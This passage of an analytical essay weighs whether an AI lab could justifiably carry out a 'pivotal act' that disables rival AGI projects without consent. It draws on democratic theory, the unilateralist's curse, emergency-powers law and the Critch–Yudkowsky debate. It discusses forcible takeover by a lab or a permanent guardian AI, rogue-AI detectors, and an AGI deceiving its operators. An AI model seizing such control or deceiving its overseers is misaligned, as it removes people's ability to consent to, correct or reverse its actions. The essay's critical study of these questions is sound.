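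The post also reported that senior scholars had privately warned Cremer and Kemp that they could lose funding if they criticised leading figures. Several grantmakers replied that they wouldn't hold such criticism against anyone, and the philosopher Will MacAskill offered to fund more of it. Even if the warnings were mistaken, a group that relies on internal debate to catch its errors has a problem if its members are afraid to join in.

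### Why AI development may concentrate decisions

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the trouble starts with what AI companies are trying to build, and identifies three commitments in the goals of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. The first is competition with humans, in which developers measure progress by whether a machine matches or beats people. The second is autonomy, the aim that machines work without human input or oversight. The third is centralisation, in which a small group of engineers comes to direct a great deal of money and decision-making.

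They argue that competition and autonomy produce centralisation. If a company wants to show that a machine is intelligent by itself, every outside contributor weakens the claim, so the company has reason to put more resources into one system and involve fewer people in making it. Their main example is OpenAI's language model GPT-3. By their account, Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development in one year, through a staff of about 150. They estimate that this was roughly as much money per person as the Soviet state planning agency directed in 1975.

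This explains why few people build each system, but not why there should be few systems. Yudkowsky expects weaker and weaker groups to become able to build them. If he is right, the concentration that Siddarth and colleagues describe would not last on its own, but a pivotal act that stopped the other projects would make it permanent.

Soviet central planners couldn't see local conditions, so they pursued crude targets and in practice left many decisions to people lower down. They also imposed their own values on everyone else. Siddarth and colleagues expect both problems in AI and rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise that universal central planning will benefit all of humanity.

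AI progress has weakened several of Siddarth and colleagues' factual premises. They called the pursuit of human-level AI unproductive, doubted that general intelligence was a meaningful goal, and held that the focus on autonomy rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence, which they see as a property of societies more than of individuals. General-purpose models now prove new mathematical theorems and complete long software tasks. These models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so their abilities have a social origin, but they can do much of this work without human help. The premise that this kind of AI brings disappointing economic gains is harder to judge. Siddarth and colleagues rely on the slowdown in productivity growth since the mid-1970s, and they acknowledge that automation in that period didn't use the tools now called AI.

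The political argument holds only if control stays with a few people who are unable or unwilling to represent everyone else. It doesn't depend on the premises that have weakened. Control over a system that barely works gives its owners little power, but the more the system can do, the more it matters that a few people choose its goals.

As an alternative, Siddarth and colleagues want investment in many smaller technologies that complement human abilities and let people take part in setting goals. They cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as examples. Such investment could make society less dependent on a few laboratories, but it would not stop a reckless rival from finishing a superintelligence.

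### Landemore on why many heads may be better

Cremer and Kemp also say that democratic procedures find better answers, relying on the work of the political theorist Hélène Landemore. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) argues that a people's collective intelligence depends more on how differently its members think than on how able each of them is. Moore (2016), in *A review of Landemore's Democratic Reason*, sets out the steps of her argument. People differ in their perspectives, interpretations, rules of thumb and predictive models. A group that is more varied in these ways will decide better than a less varied group, even one whose members are individually smarter. Including more people tends to add variety, and democracy is the procedure that includes everyone.

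Suppose the true chance that an AI system will escape control is 20 percent. Four experts with the same training all say 10 percent. Four other people say 5, 8, 33 and 34 percent. Each of them is further from the truth than any of the experts, but their average is exactly 20 percent because their errors cancel out. The experts' average is still 10 percent because they all make the same error.

In problem-solving, too, able people often use similar methods and get stuck at the same point. A less able person with a different method may then see a way forward. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page showed this in a mathematical model and computer simulations. Landemore adds that deliberation brings the different ideas together and majority rule with universal suffrage turns them into a decision.

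Landemore concludes that a democratic procedure will probably decide better than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), a critique of her book, stresses how heavily her argument relies on Hong and Page. Critics object that Hong and Page's simulations strongly favoured diverse groups from the start and tell us little about real politics. The four outsiders in the example did well only because their errors cancelled out. If they had all watched the same film about killer robots, they might all have erred in the same direction, with estimates of 60, 65, 70 and 75 percent.

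The argument also supports something less than democracy. A laboratory could assemble a panel of engineers, diplomats, farmers and priests from many countries and get much of the benefit without giving anyone else a vote. This would still be better than the laboratory's staff deciding alone. Landemore's reasoning is most useful as a warning about the staff, because people who chose the same career, read the same essays and work for the same company are likely to make the same mistakes.

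### Whether an AI could consult everyone

These critics mostly assume that a small group can't find out what everyone else thinks. A superintelligence might be able to, either by interviewing eight billion people in their own languages or by predicting their answers, as it would under coherent extrapolated volition.

This reply weakens Landemore's argument the most. An AI that could reproduce every human perspective and method would have the diversity that she credits to the public, so her argument would no longer favour the public over the AI. The AI would also know the local conditions that Soviet planners did not, but somebody would still have to tell it what to plan for. Cremer and Kemp would get far better evidence about what people value. But they also want citizens to be able to reject a policy before anyone carries it out, and interviews alone would not allow that.

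In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that politics is the wrong kind of activity for AI to take over. His objection concerns what AI is unable to do, rather than what people should forbid it to do. Calculation suits problems with a settled goal, but political decisions, in the strict sense, are about what the goal should be when the situation is ambiguous and people disagree.

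This is a risky forecast about machines, because AI has already done many things that people thought it couldn't. A narrower version would be harder for advances in AI to refute. Suppose the residents of a town have no settled view on whether to build a park or housing until they have argued about it, and the result depends on who speaks and what compromises they invent. A superintelligence might predict that they would choose the park. If it built the park based on that prediction, the residents would never have made the choice. The prediction might also have been different if the AI had imagined a different chairman running the debate.

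Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give a more technical account of why prediction can't replace taking part. They call AI design solipsistic when developers treat the world as a source of feedback that doesn't change in response to the system. In one example, three competing AI services make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Although every system does its job, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

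Machine learning usually models an agent as following a policy in an environment with fixed rules for how one state leads to the next. Once people and other programs react to the agent, those rules depend on its policy, so it can score much higher in training than in use. Trivedi and colleagues show that a change that raises the training score can lower the score in use, but only when the other actors respond strongly and their responses hurt the agent.

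A superintelligence could try to predict these responses as well, but Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it would succeed. Its arrival would create situations with no precedent in its data, people would react to its predictions, and the number of possible combinations of behaviour would be too large to model. A forecaster can sometimes account for people's reactions. Suppose a party would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but would lose half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 60 percent would be wrong, because the party would then get 55. The forecaster could instead solve *x* = 60 − 0.5(*x* − 50), publish the answer of 56.7 percent, and be right.

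But the forecaster has then changed the election result by more than three points. Many social situations also have several stable outcomes, so more than one forecast could come true, and an AI that announced one would in effect be choosing the outcome. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society selects good stable outcomes and avoids bad ones. They argue that even an AI that predicted perfectly could not legitimately make this selection, because people need procedures for contributing what they know, demanding reasons and contesting the result. An AI that satisfies people's preferences may also be shaping them.

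Trivedi and colleagues' mathematical result applies when other actors can respond in ways that hurt the agent, so it doesn't show that a decisive actor would fail. A singleton could prevent those responses. That would make its plans more reliable by taking away everyone else's power to resist, which is what democratic critics fear. Trivedi and colleagues also consider the view that one well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting ones. They reply that a single system has no backup if its alignment is slightly wrong, but accept that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing.

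### The unilateralist's curse

A small group can also go wrong because it is one of several that could act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone, the actor with the most optimistic estimate of the step's value decides the outcome, and that estimate is usually too high.

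Suppose an act has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Five actors each estimate its value with an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each actor acts if its estimate is positive, which requires an error greater than 1.

- The chance that a given actor makes so large an error is *p* = 0.16.
- The chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, or 58 percent.
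- The chance that at least three do, so that a majority favours the act, is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵, or 3 percent.

Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the estimates are right on average.

Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939, Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. The laboratory could be wrong about its rival in the same way.

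Actors can reduce the problem without talking to each other if each asks what the act is probably worth, assuming its own estimate is the highest. In one version of the model, each of two actors should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. Because humans are poor at such calculations, Bostrom and colleagues also suggest following existing laws, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. An actor can still think the others are wrong while deferring to them in what it does.

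The 3 percent figure holds only if the actors' errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a majority would wrongly favour the act about 11 percent of the time, and at least one actor would go ahead about 41 percent of the time. With perfect correlation, both figures would be 16 percent, because five actors would be no better than one. A shared bias would be worse. If all five overestimated the act's value by 1 on top of their independent errors, each actor would favour it half the time, as would a majority, and at least one would go ahead 97 percent of the time. AI laboratories that hire from the same universities and rely on the same safety tests probably have some correlated errors and some shared bias.

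A vote among laboratories would also leave out most of the people affected. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of three actors favour an initiative, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They also point out that some people lack the means to carry out an initiative only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed them. Researchers who refused to work on superintelligence because they considered it too dangerous would have no say in a vote among those who build it.

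In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) doubts that the curse causes much trouble in ordinary life. He observes that a chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because years of testing follow. International negotiations also make governments share information before they act. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three categories.

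### The risk of blocking a needed act

Deferring to others can also prevent something good. If an act has a true value of +1 and each of the five actors has a veto, the same arithmetic gives a 58 percent chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues mention as examples treaties that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members. If the actors' errors are independent, the voting rule determines which mistake is more likely.

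| Rule for five actors | Chance that a harmful act (value −1) goes ahead | Chance that a needed act (value +1) doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two must agree | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three must agree | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule of conformity, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the others with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others, and argues that people already defer to one another too much. A commenter on that essay points out that a majority can be weak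 evidence. If 90 percent of people take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than the guru's view alone, and a dissenting 10 percent who reached their conclusion independently may be better evidence.

Most of these heroes did something unlike a pivotal act. Ellsberg gave the public information and let it decide what to do, while Tubman and Schindler rescued people from governments that were enslaving or murdering them. None of them took control of anyone else's future. Their example supports an employee who exposes a dangerous AI project more than a laboratory that disables everyone else's computers.

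The model also assumes that the act has one true value, which every actor is trying to estimate. If the actors disagree about what is good, as Cremer and Kemp expect, a vote decides whose values prevail but doesn't correct anyone's error. Even if they share values, requiring three votes out of five makes sense only if acting by mistake and failing to act by mistake are about equally bad. Someone who thinks that a failure to act would end in extinction, and that a mistaken act would at worst start a war humanity survives, might want to require only two votes. But the belief that inaction means extinction is one of the estimates in dispute, and the actor that most wants to proceed is likely to hold it most firmly.

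## Whether an emergency can justify acting without consent

Democracies already let officials act first and seek approval afterwards when waiting would be fatal. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which usually give the executive extra powers and let it restrict some rights. A supporter of the laboratory can argue that its case is stronger than anything those provisions were written for, because if the rival's system kills everyone, nobody will be left to govern themselves or be consulted. The supporter can add that almost everyone alive would presumably agree to be saved if someone could ask them in time.

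The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman accepts part of this. In *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), he rejects the view that a government must protect every right at all times, because no democratic government could keep public support that way after a devastating attack. He also sets out an "existential rationale" for emergency powers, which concerns threats to the survival of the state, not of humanity. A constitution's drafters can't foresee the details of such a threat, so any limit they write might forbid the one measure the government turns out to need. Abraham Lincoln defended his suspension of habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) on similar grounds, asking whether the government should collapse to keep a single law from being broken.

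But Lincoln faced a rebellion that everyone could see, while the laboratory is acting on a forecast. People who would agree to be rescued from a real danger might not agree to this particular rescue by this laboratory, based on evidence they haven't seen.

### Excusing one act

A passer-by who sees smoke may break down a neighbour's door to put out the fire, but owes the neighbour an explanation and perhaps a new door, and gains no right to live in the house. Similarly, an emergency might excuse the laboratory for disabling its rival's computers once. But stopping anyone from rebuilding them for the next twenty years is a form of government, and the excuse for disabling them doesn't give the laboratory a right to govern. Soares's promise to return control is consistent with this distinction, but nobody outside the group could enforce the promise.

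Lawyers disagree about whether the law itself should authorize emergency action. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* describes one camp that wants emergency powers written into law and constrained, and another that thinks serious crises call for responses outside the law. Oren Gross, who belongs to the second camp, proposes in *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) that officials who think a crisis requires it should break the law openly and face legal liability unless their fellow citizens ratify what they did. Judges would then not have to stretch the law to approve a desperate measure and so leave a precedent for the next government. Ackerman worries that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue will stir up fear so they can continue it.

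Gross's model is probably the best one available to the laboratory, which would have to disclose everything and stand trial. The trial would be a check only if a court could still punish the laboratory, so the laboratory would first have to surrender the AI that had disabled every competing project on Earth. The court would also lack the most important evidence. It could examine the damage after a house fire, but if the rival's system never runs, nobody will find out whether it would have killed everyone.

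### Roman dictators and later ones

The Roman Republic had a solution to some of these problems. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so he had a reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator held power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. His term was six months, and nobody could renew it. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom overstayed or named another dictator to follow him. Sulla and Julius Caesar later held the title without the six-month limit, and Caesar became dictator for life.

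The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later became a prominent Nazi, distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator suspends a constitution in order to protect it, and the task ends when normal conditions return. A sovereign dictator uses exceptional power to replace the existing order with a new one. The early Roman dictators were commissarial. Sulla, who was commissioned to give the republic new laws, came closer to being a sovereign dictator.

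Schmitt also thought that no set of rules could govern an emergency. In his view, as Current Affairs' *The Politics of Emergencies* (2020) explains, ordinary law lasts only as long as the sovereign decides not to suspend it, and the sovereign is whoever makes that decision. If he was right, testing emergency powers against rules would be pointless. But Rome gave the decision to invoke emergency powers and the powers themselves to different people, and this arrangement worked for three centuries. *The Bound Executive* (2021) uses the 2020 pandemic to question the related belief that other branches can't restrain the executive in a crisis because only the executive has the speed and information to handle one.

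John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino built on the Roman case in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), a typology of emergency powers. In the Roman model, one body decides that there is an emergency, another uses the powers, and the aim is to restore the previous order. Article 16 of the French constitution instead lets the president both declare the emergency and exercise the powers. Charles de Gaulle used it in 1961 against an attempted military coup in Algeria, and kept it in force for months after the coup failed. Ferejohn and Pasquino contrast constitutional emergency powers with a legislative model, in which parliament passes an ordinary statute giving the executive temporary special powers. Stable democracies have mostly preferred this model since the Second World War. It keeps the legislature involved, though temporary statutes can easily remain in force.

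These cases suggest five questions about any emergency power: who declares the emergency, who acts, what ends it, who reviews it, and what can be undone.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

To bring emergencies to an end, Ackerman proposes making each renewal harder than the last. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks at most if it wasn't. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months, after which each renewal would need a larger share of the votes.

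| Vote | Period covered | Votes needed | Members who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Months 1 and 2 | 51 | 50 |
| Second | Months 3 and 4 | 60 | 41 |
| Third | Months 5 and 6 | 70 | 31 |
| Fourth and later | Two months each time | 80 | 21 |

Suppose 90 members support the emergency at first and seven withdraw their support before each later vote. Support would be 90, 83, 76 and then 69, so the emergency would end after six months, when the fourth vote failed. If every renewal needed only a simple majority, the emergency would last a year. A governing party with 60 seats and no allies could renew an emergency indefinitely under simple majority rule, but it would lose the third vote under Ackerman's rule.

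After its experience of emergency rule under apartheid, South Africa adopted a shorter version in which the threshold rises no higher than 60 percent. Ackerman points out that the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in the 1999 election, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely by itself. He also criticises Poland's constitution as too strict, because it allows only one extension and then ends the emergency even if the danger remains, which gives the government a reason to break the law. In The American Prospect, he writes that he is not committed to the exact figures.

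A legislature can't judge an emergency if the executive controls the facts, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. The committees would decide what to publish and brief other legislators before each vote, in secret if necessary. An inquest led by the opposition would report within a year of the emergency's end.

Ackerman designed his proposal for terrorism, which he thinks will not destroy a Western democracy but could frighten the public into letting the government become permanently too strong. He allows that a free hand may be reasonable when a state is fighting for survival, because a state about to collapse may have no long run to protect. A supporter of the laboratory will say that superintelligence belongs in that category. But a successful pivotal act is supposed to give humanity a long run, so its planners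 can't leave the effects on future liberty for later.

### What emergencies do to democracies

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They describe an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). For that version, they took 54 cases of substantial decline from a database of expert ratings, matched them with records of declared emergencies, and controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality. Most of the declines were gradual and carried out by elected leaders. When an emergency coincided with a serious decline, the democracy went on to collapse 86 percent of the time.

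The 75 percent is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, the chance under an emergency would be 3.5 percent. Over five years, that would raise the risk from about 10 percent to about 16 percent, so most democracies would not start to erode.

It is also uncertain how much of the increase the emergencies cause. The earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of democracies and the same years but put the figure at 59 percent, so the size of the effect seems to depend on coding or statistical choices. That version compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. Leaders who already intend to dismantle a democracy have a motive to declare an emergency, and controlling for national income doesn't account for that motive.

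After a failed coup in Turkey in 2016, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. But his party had begun tightening its control of the courts and the media years earlier, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. The emergency sped this up, but nobody can say how far it would have gone otherwise. The institute's five cases (South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey) are all countries where democracy had declined substantially, so they show how leaders use emergencies but not how often emergencies end badly.

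Peltz found in *The abuse of emergency provisions* that, in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those declared over domestic events caused by people were. If emergency powers alone caused the decline, some decline should also follow natural disasters, so the political conflict behind the declaration, or the motives of the person making it, probably matters a good deal. A pivotal act would be an emergency measure against human opponents, so the reassuring result for natural disasters doesn't apply to it. Peltz also found abuse less likely where there was an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate.

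Governments don't always follow the legal rules for declaring emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies 115 of 853 declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. It also finds that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them, perhaps because the extra requirement tempts governments to bypass it.

A state of emergency can also outlast its cause. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* reports that in March 2020 the Hungarian parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Hungary went through successive states of emergency from 2015 onwards over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, often with powers unrelated to the crisis.

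When South Korean President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to seize the National Assembly, large crowds, parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces stopped him in one night. That defence depended on the president needing the cooperation of people who could hold back, which an actor with an obedient AI to carry out orders would not need.

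### A laboratory, a state and a guardian

None of these studies covers a company that disables other people's computers, let alone an AI ruler. But the five questions apply to both.

| Question | Private laboratory | Single state | Permanent guardian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency? | The laboratory | The government, perhaps with its legislature | The builders at first, then the AI |
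| Who acts? | The laboratory | The government or its agents | The AI |
| What ends it? | The laboratory's own decision | A vote, court ruling or deadline, if the law provides one | Nothing |
| Who reviews it? | Courts, if they can still compel the laboratory | Courts and opposition at home, but nobody for the foreigners affected | Nobody able to overrule the AI |
| What can be undone? | Owners can replace chips, but deaths are final | The same, and a war may follow | Very little, unless the AI agrees |

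The laboratory does worst on the first two questions. A Roman consul who called for a dictator gave up power to somebody else, whereas a laboratory that declares an emergency gets rid of its competitors. Its staff may be sincere, but their employer gains if they believe the worst about the rival. One way to restore the Roman incentive would be to require any laboratory that stops the others to hand over or destroy its own system too. A supporter might object that somebody will need that AI to solve alignment or keep the peace, but it doesn't follow that the laboratory should keep it.

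A state has legislators, judges and an opposition, and it may have a legal claim to self-defence that a company lacks. But its legislators don't represent people in other countries. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so even if 80 percent of Congress voted to destroy data centres abroad, the vote would not show what most of the people affected wanted. Roman dictators were barred from waging offensive wars, so they could only defend the community that had appointed them.

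Emergency powers suit a short intervention. If a block on advanced AI had to last twenty years under Ackerman's scheme, it would need about 120 votes, nearly all of them with 80 percent support. Even if each vote had a 99 percent chance of passing, the chance of winning all 120 would be about 30 percent. A block that lasts for decades needs ordinary law or a treaty, which people can debate and amend at normal speed. Climate change, another danger that lasts for decades, has prompted a similar dispute. Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace deny that states could ever be justified in using "authoritarian" emergency powers against it, partly because they consider such powers inherently dangerous. Mittiga (2025) disagrees with them in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*.

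A permanent guardian AI doesn't fit the theory of emergency powers, because it has no normal order to restore. In Schmitt's terms it would be a sovereign dictator, and the emergency would explain only how it came to power. Even Goertzel's guardian, limited to 200 years, would serve the equivalent of 400 consecutive six-month Roman terms. An AI could come closer to being a commissarial dictator if it had one task, such as disabling a particular hostile system, held power for weeks, and left humans the means to dismiss it. It would then be a delegate in Dahl's sense, since people could take back the power they had given it.

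### Whether a public body could authorise the act in advance

The laboratory's main excuse for acting without consent is that it has no time to ask for it. Three months may be too short for governments to negotiate a joint mandate. But Ackerman would let an executive act alone in an emergency for two weeks at most, and by that standard the laboratory has time to present its evidence to a committee of its own legislature.

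The legislature could also decide beforehand who may act in an emergency. Germany's constitution provides a joint committee of its two chambers that takes over if parliament can't convene, so a small body can act quickly with authority that elected representatives gave it in advance. A law on dangerous AI might set up a panel of seven people with no stake in any AI company, most of them chosen by the opposition. If five agreed that a system was about to escape control, they could order a specified data centre shut down for sixty days. They would have to report to the legislature within a week. The laboratory could supply evidence and technical help, but it would no longer give itself the authority to act. Critch likewise wants public institutions rather than a single developer to hold shutdown powers.

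The public can know that the panel exists, who sits on it and what it may order, even if the target and the method stay secret. Ackerman notes that much sensitive information about security operations loses its value within a week or so, and his committees could publish it then. A publicly known power might deter reckless projects, but it might also lead a foreign rival to hide its computers or attack first.

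If the plan works only when nobody outside a small circle knows that such a power exists, the public can't have authorised it. A few legislators could still approve it in a closed session. Their approval would be a much weaker authorisation than a public law, but stronger than the laboratory's own decision, because somebody with no stake in the outcome could say no.

Yudkowsky thinks every act that would work is politically unacceptable, which suggests that a legislature asked to approve one might well refuse. A laboratory that went ahead after a refusal could no longer say that it had lacked the time to ask. It would have to claim a right to overrule a public body that had heard the evidence and disagreed. An emergency doesn't give it that right, so it would have to argue that its judgment was better than the legislature's.

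### Scarry on thinking beforehand

Governments often say that an emergency leaves no time for deliberation. The literary critic Elaine Scarry calls this claim spurious and argues that people can do much of the thinking in advance. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (Scarry, 2012), she defends an ideal she calls "equality of survival" and looks for procedures that ordinary citizens can learn. Switzerland built fallout shelters for its whole population, and The Christian Century describes how Swiss citizens routinely practise the tasks they would carry out in a crisis. Similarly, a bystander trained in resuscitation can act within seconds because other people worked out the steps years before.

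For AI, this would mean drills for cutting power to a data centre, agreed warning signs, and officials who already know whom to call in other countries. Citizens could debate these measures before an emergency happened.

Some dangers would move too fast for such procedures. A nuclear missile can reach its target in about half an hour, which is one reason the United States lets the president alone order a launch. An AI might spread even faster, and in a way nobody had rehearsed. A legislature can prepare for some of these dangers by authorizing a single duty officer or an automatic trigger to shut a system down, but it can't prepare for a danger nobody imagined. An engineer who finds an AI copying itself to outside computers should shut it down without waiting for permission, and few democrats would object.

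Scarry goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons, which let one person kill millions, can't be reconciled with government by consent, and that countries should eliminate them instead of looking for a better way to decide on their use. The corresponding advice for AI is to avoid building systems that would leave humanity dependent on a decision made in minutes. This doesn't help a laboratory whose rival has already built such a system, and a country could follow the advice safely only if others did too.

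But her argument counts against calling a pivotal act an emergency measure. The engineer acts on the spot and on the company's own premises. A laboratory needs months to plan how to disable every other advanced project in the world, and in that time it could look for somebody with the authority to approve or forbid the plan. The laboratory may also have helped create the emergency, since racing towards superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to hurry. That wouldn't make it wrong to stop a rival that really was about to kill everyone, but the laboratory would have to answer for its part in the race as well as for the attack.

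## Whether the world can coordinate without a decisive actor

In two posts in 2022, Critch argued that a laboratory with months to plan a pivotal act should use that time to ask other people for help, and that an organisation preparing to stop everyone else by force does harm long before it has an AI that could do so. Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the help would probably be too weak or come too late. The dispute is partly about how governments and companies react after seeing AI do something dangerous, and events since July 2026 provide some evidence.

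### What the plan does to the planners

Critch's first post is about organisations that intend to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project against the owners' will. They might wipe competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, generate media campaigns to get the projects shut down legally, or demonstrate a weapon and threaten to use it. He calls all of these forcible, even if nobody gets hurt, because they violate private property or the norms of public communication.

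An organisation with such a plan has to recruit people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to notice and stop cooperating with it. He also expects that, as people come and go, anyone who questions the plan will start to look like an outsider, and colleagues will suspect one another of being ready to abandon it. If the team ever controls a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use that system before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly and make extinction more likely. Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that the chief executive would have to worry that developers willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with a thumb drive and turn an AI against their own employer.

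Competitors would react as well. If they learned that a laboratory meant to destroy everyone's chips, they would fear for their equipment and their own safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and injure people. They would have a strong reason to finish first and carry out a pivotal act of their own, which would speed up the race the plan was meant to end.

Critch bases this on reasoning about how people behave and offers no cases. He thought at the time that none of the successful laboratories had such a plan. His argument that such a plan would frighten competitors also depends on their finding out about it, though staff who change jobs do take secrets with them.

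One commenter thought the developer's attitude would hardly matter, because a developer with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would talk its owners into or out of a pivotal act depending on whether it was a good idea. This may be right about the final decision, but the distrust and racing that Critch describes would start years earlier, when there was no AGI to ask. Competitors would also have no way of knowing whether the AGI giving the advice was aligned.

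### Who else could act

Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that other projects would probably build a lethal one if allowed to continue. His only change to these premises is that the world, not just the first developer, would be allowing them to continue. He rejects the conclusion that the first developer should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

That conclusion assumes the developer has to do everything itself. Critch expects a company to build other surprising things on the way to AGI. It could show them to influential, neutral outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Yudkowsky's objection to Ngo, that using an AI to persuade leaders would be manipulation, doesn't apply here because people would be reacting to a demonstration.

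Critch also thinks humanity should have a way to shut down an AI that has escaped onto the internet, or one that an irresponsible country is building unsafely. He would prefer devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse to explosives, which do much wider damage. But he doesn't want AI developers to plan or build these devices. Using an AGI for such an invasive operation adds the danger that the AGI is deceiving its operators, and a developer that intended to do this would set off the fear and racing he describes.

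A government able to wreck electronics anywhere in the world would alarm its rivals even if a public agency controlled that power, so Critch's separation of roles does more to ease rivalry between companies than between states.

### The pivotal process

In the second post, Critch describes an "AI immune system" that the outsiders might achieve. The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of pulse devices would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each brought about part of it, with some designing the devices and others installing them in their own territory.

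Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act, but concludes that nobody should try to get the whole result from a single actor. He thinks a process would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody would keep raising the alarm about a group that planned to change everything by itself. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, and he admits it would involve solving a great many coordination problems.

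Coordinating without a decisive actor also gives more people a chance to refuse. One country's parliament might require every large data centre to have a remote cut-off, while another might wait to see how often the cut-off fails. If the first installations went badly, other countries would not have to follow. But a country could also refuse a cut-off that works, and one such country would be enough to give a rogue AI somewhere to run.

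Yudkowsky asked Critch what he meant by "way more secure", and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software until nobody could hack it. He also asked who would force unwilling countries to submit their computers for monitoring. Together, these questions amount to a charge that Critch had changed who acts without removing the coercion. The charge is fair as far as the example goes. Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would work, and another commenter argued that the advantages of a process are moot until somebody describes one that would work.

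An engineer in the same thread tried to work out whether anyone could build the detector. The design spreads the inspection of internet traffic across many machines. Each can send only short, encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a central computer with no other outside connection, and people review every alert before anyone acts on it. The engineer thought that such a system could resist most hacking. The harder problem was that nobody had said what evidence of a rogue AI would look like. Another commenter set out the choices:

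- A crude detector that acts readily would soon shut down every computer.
- A crude detector that acts reluctantly would miss a rogue AI.
- A precise detector that nobody updates would have to keep working against AI more advanced than anything its designers had tested it on.
- A precise detector that receives updates could be corrupted through those updates.

Even a very good detector would make many mistakes at this scale. If it checked a million computing jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day, and some might involve a hospital or a bank. The engineer also asked what an American system should do if it located a rogue AI in China or Russia. An actor that carried out a pivotal act would also have to find dangerous projects, so it would face the same difficulties unless it destroyed nearly all advanced chips.

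### Too weak or too slow

Bensinger welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but objected to Critch's wish to discourage pivotal acts, because he thought discouraging them would leave humanity unprepared if one proved necessary. He also looked for milder acts than burning chips, such as running human minds on fast computers to watch for dangerous projects and stop them.

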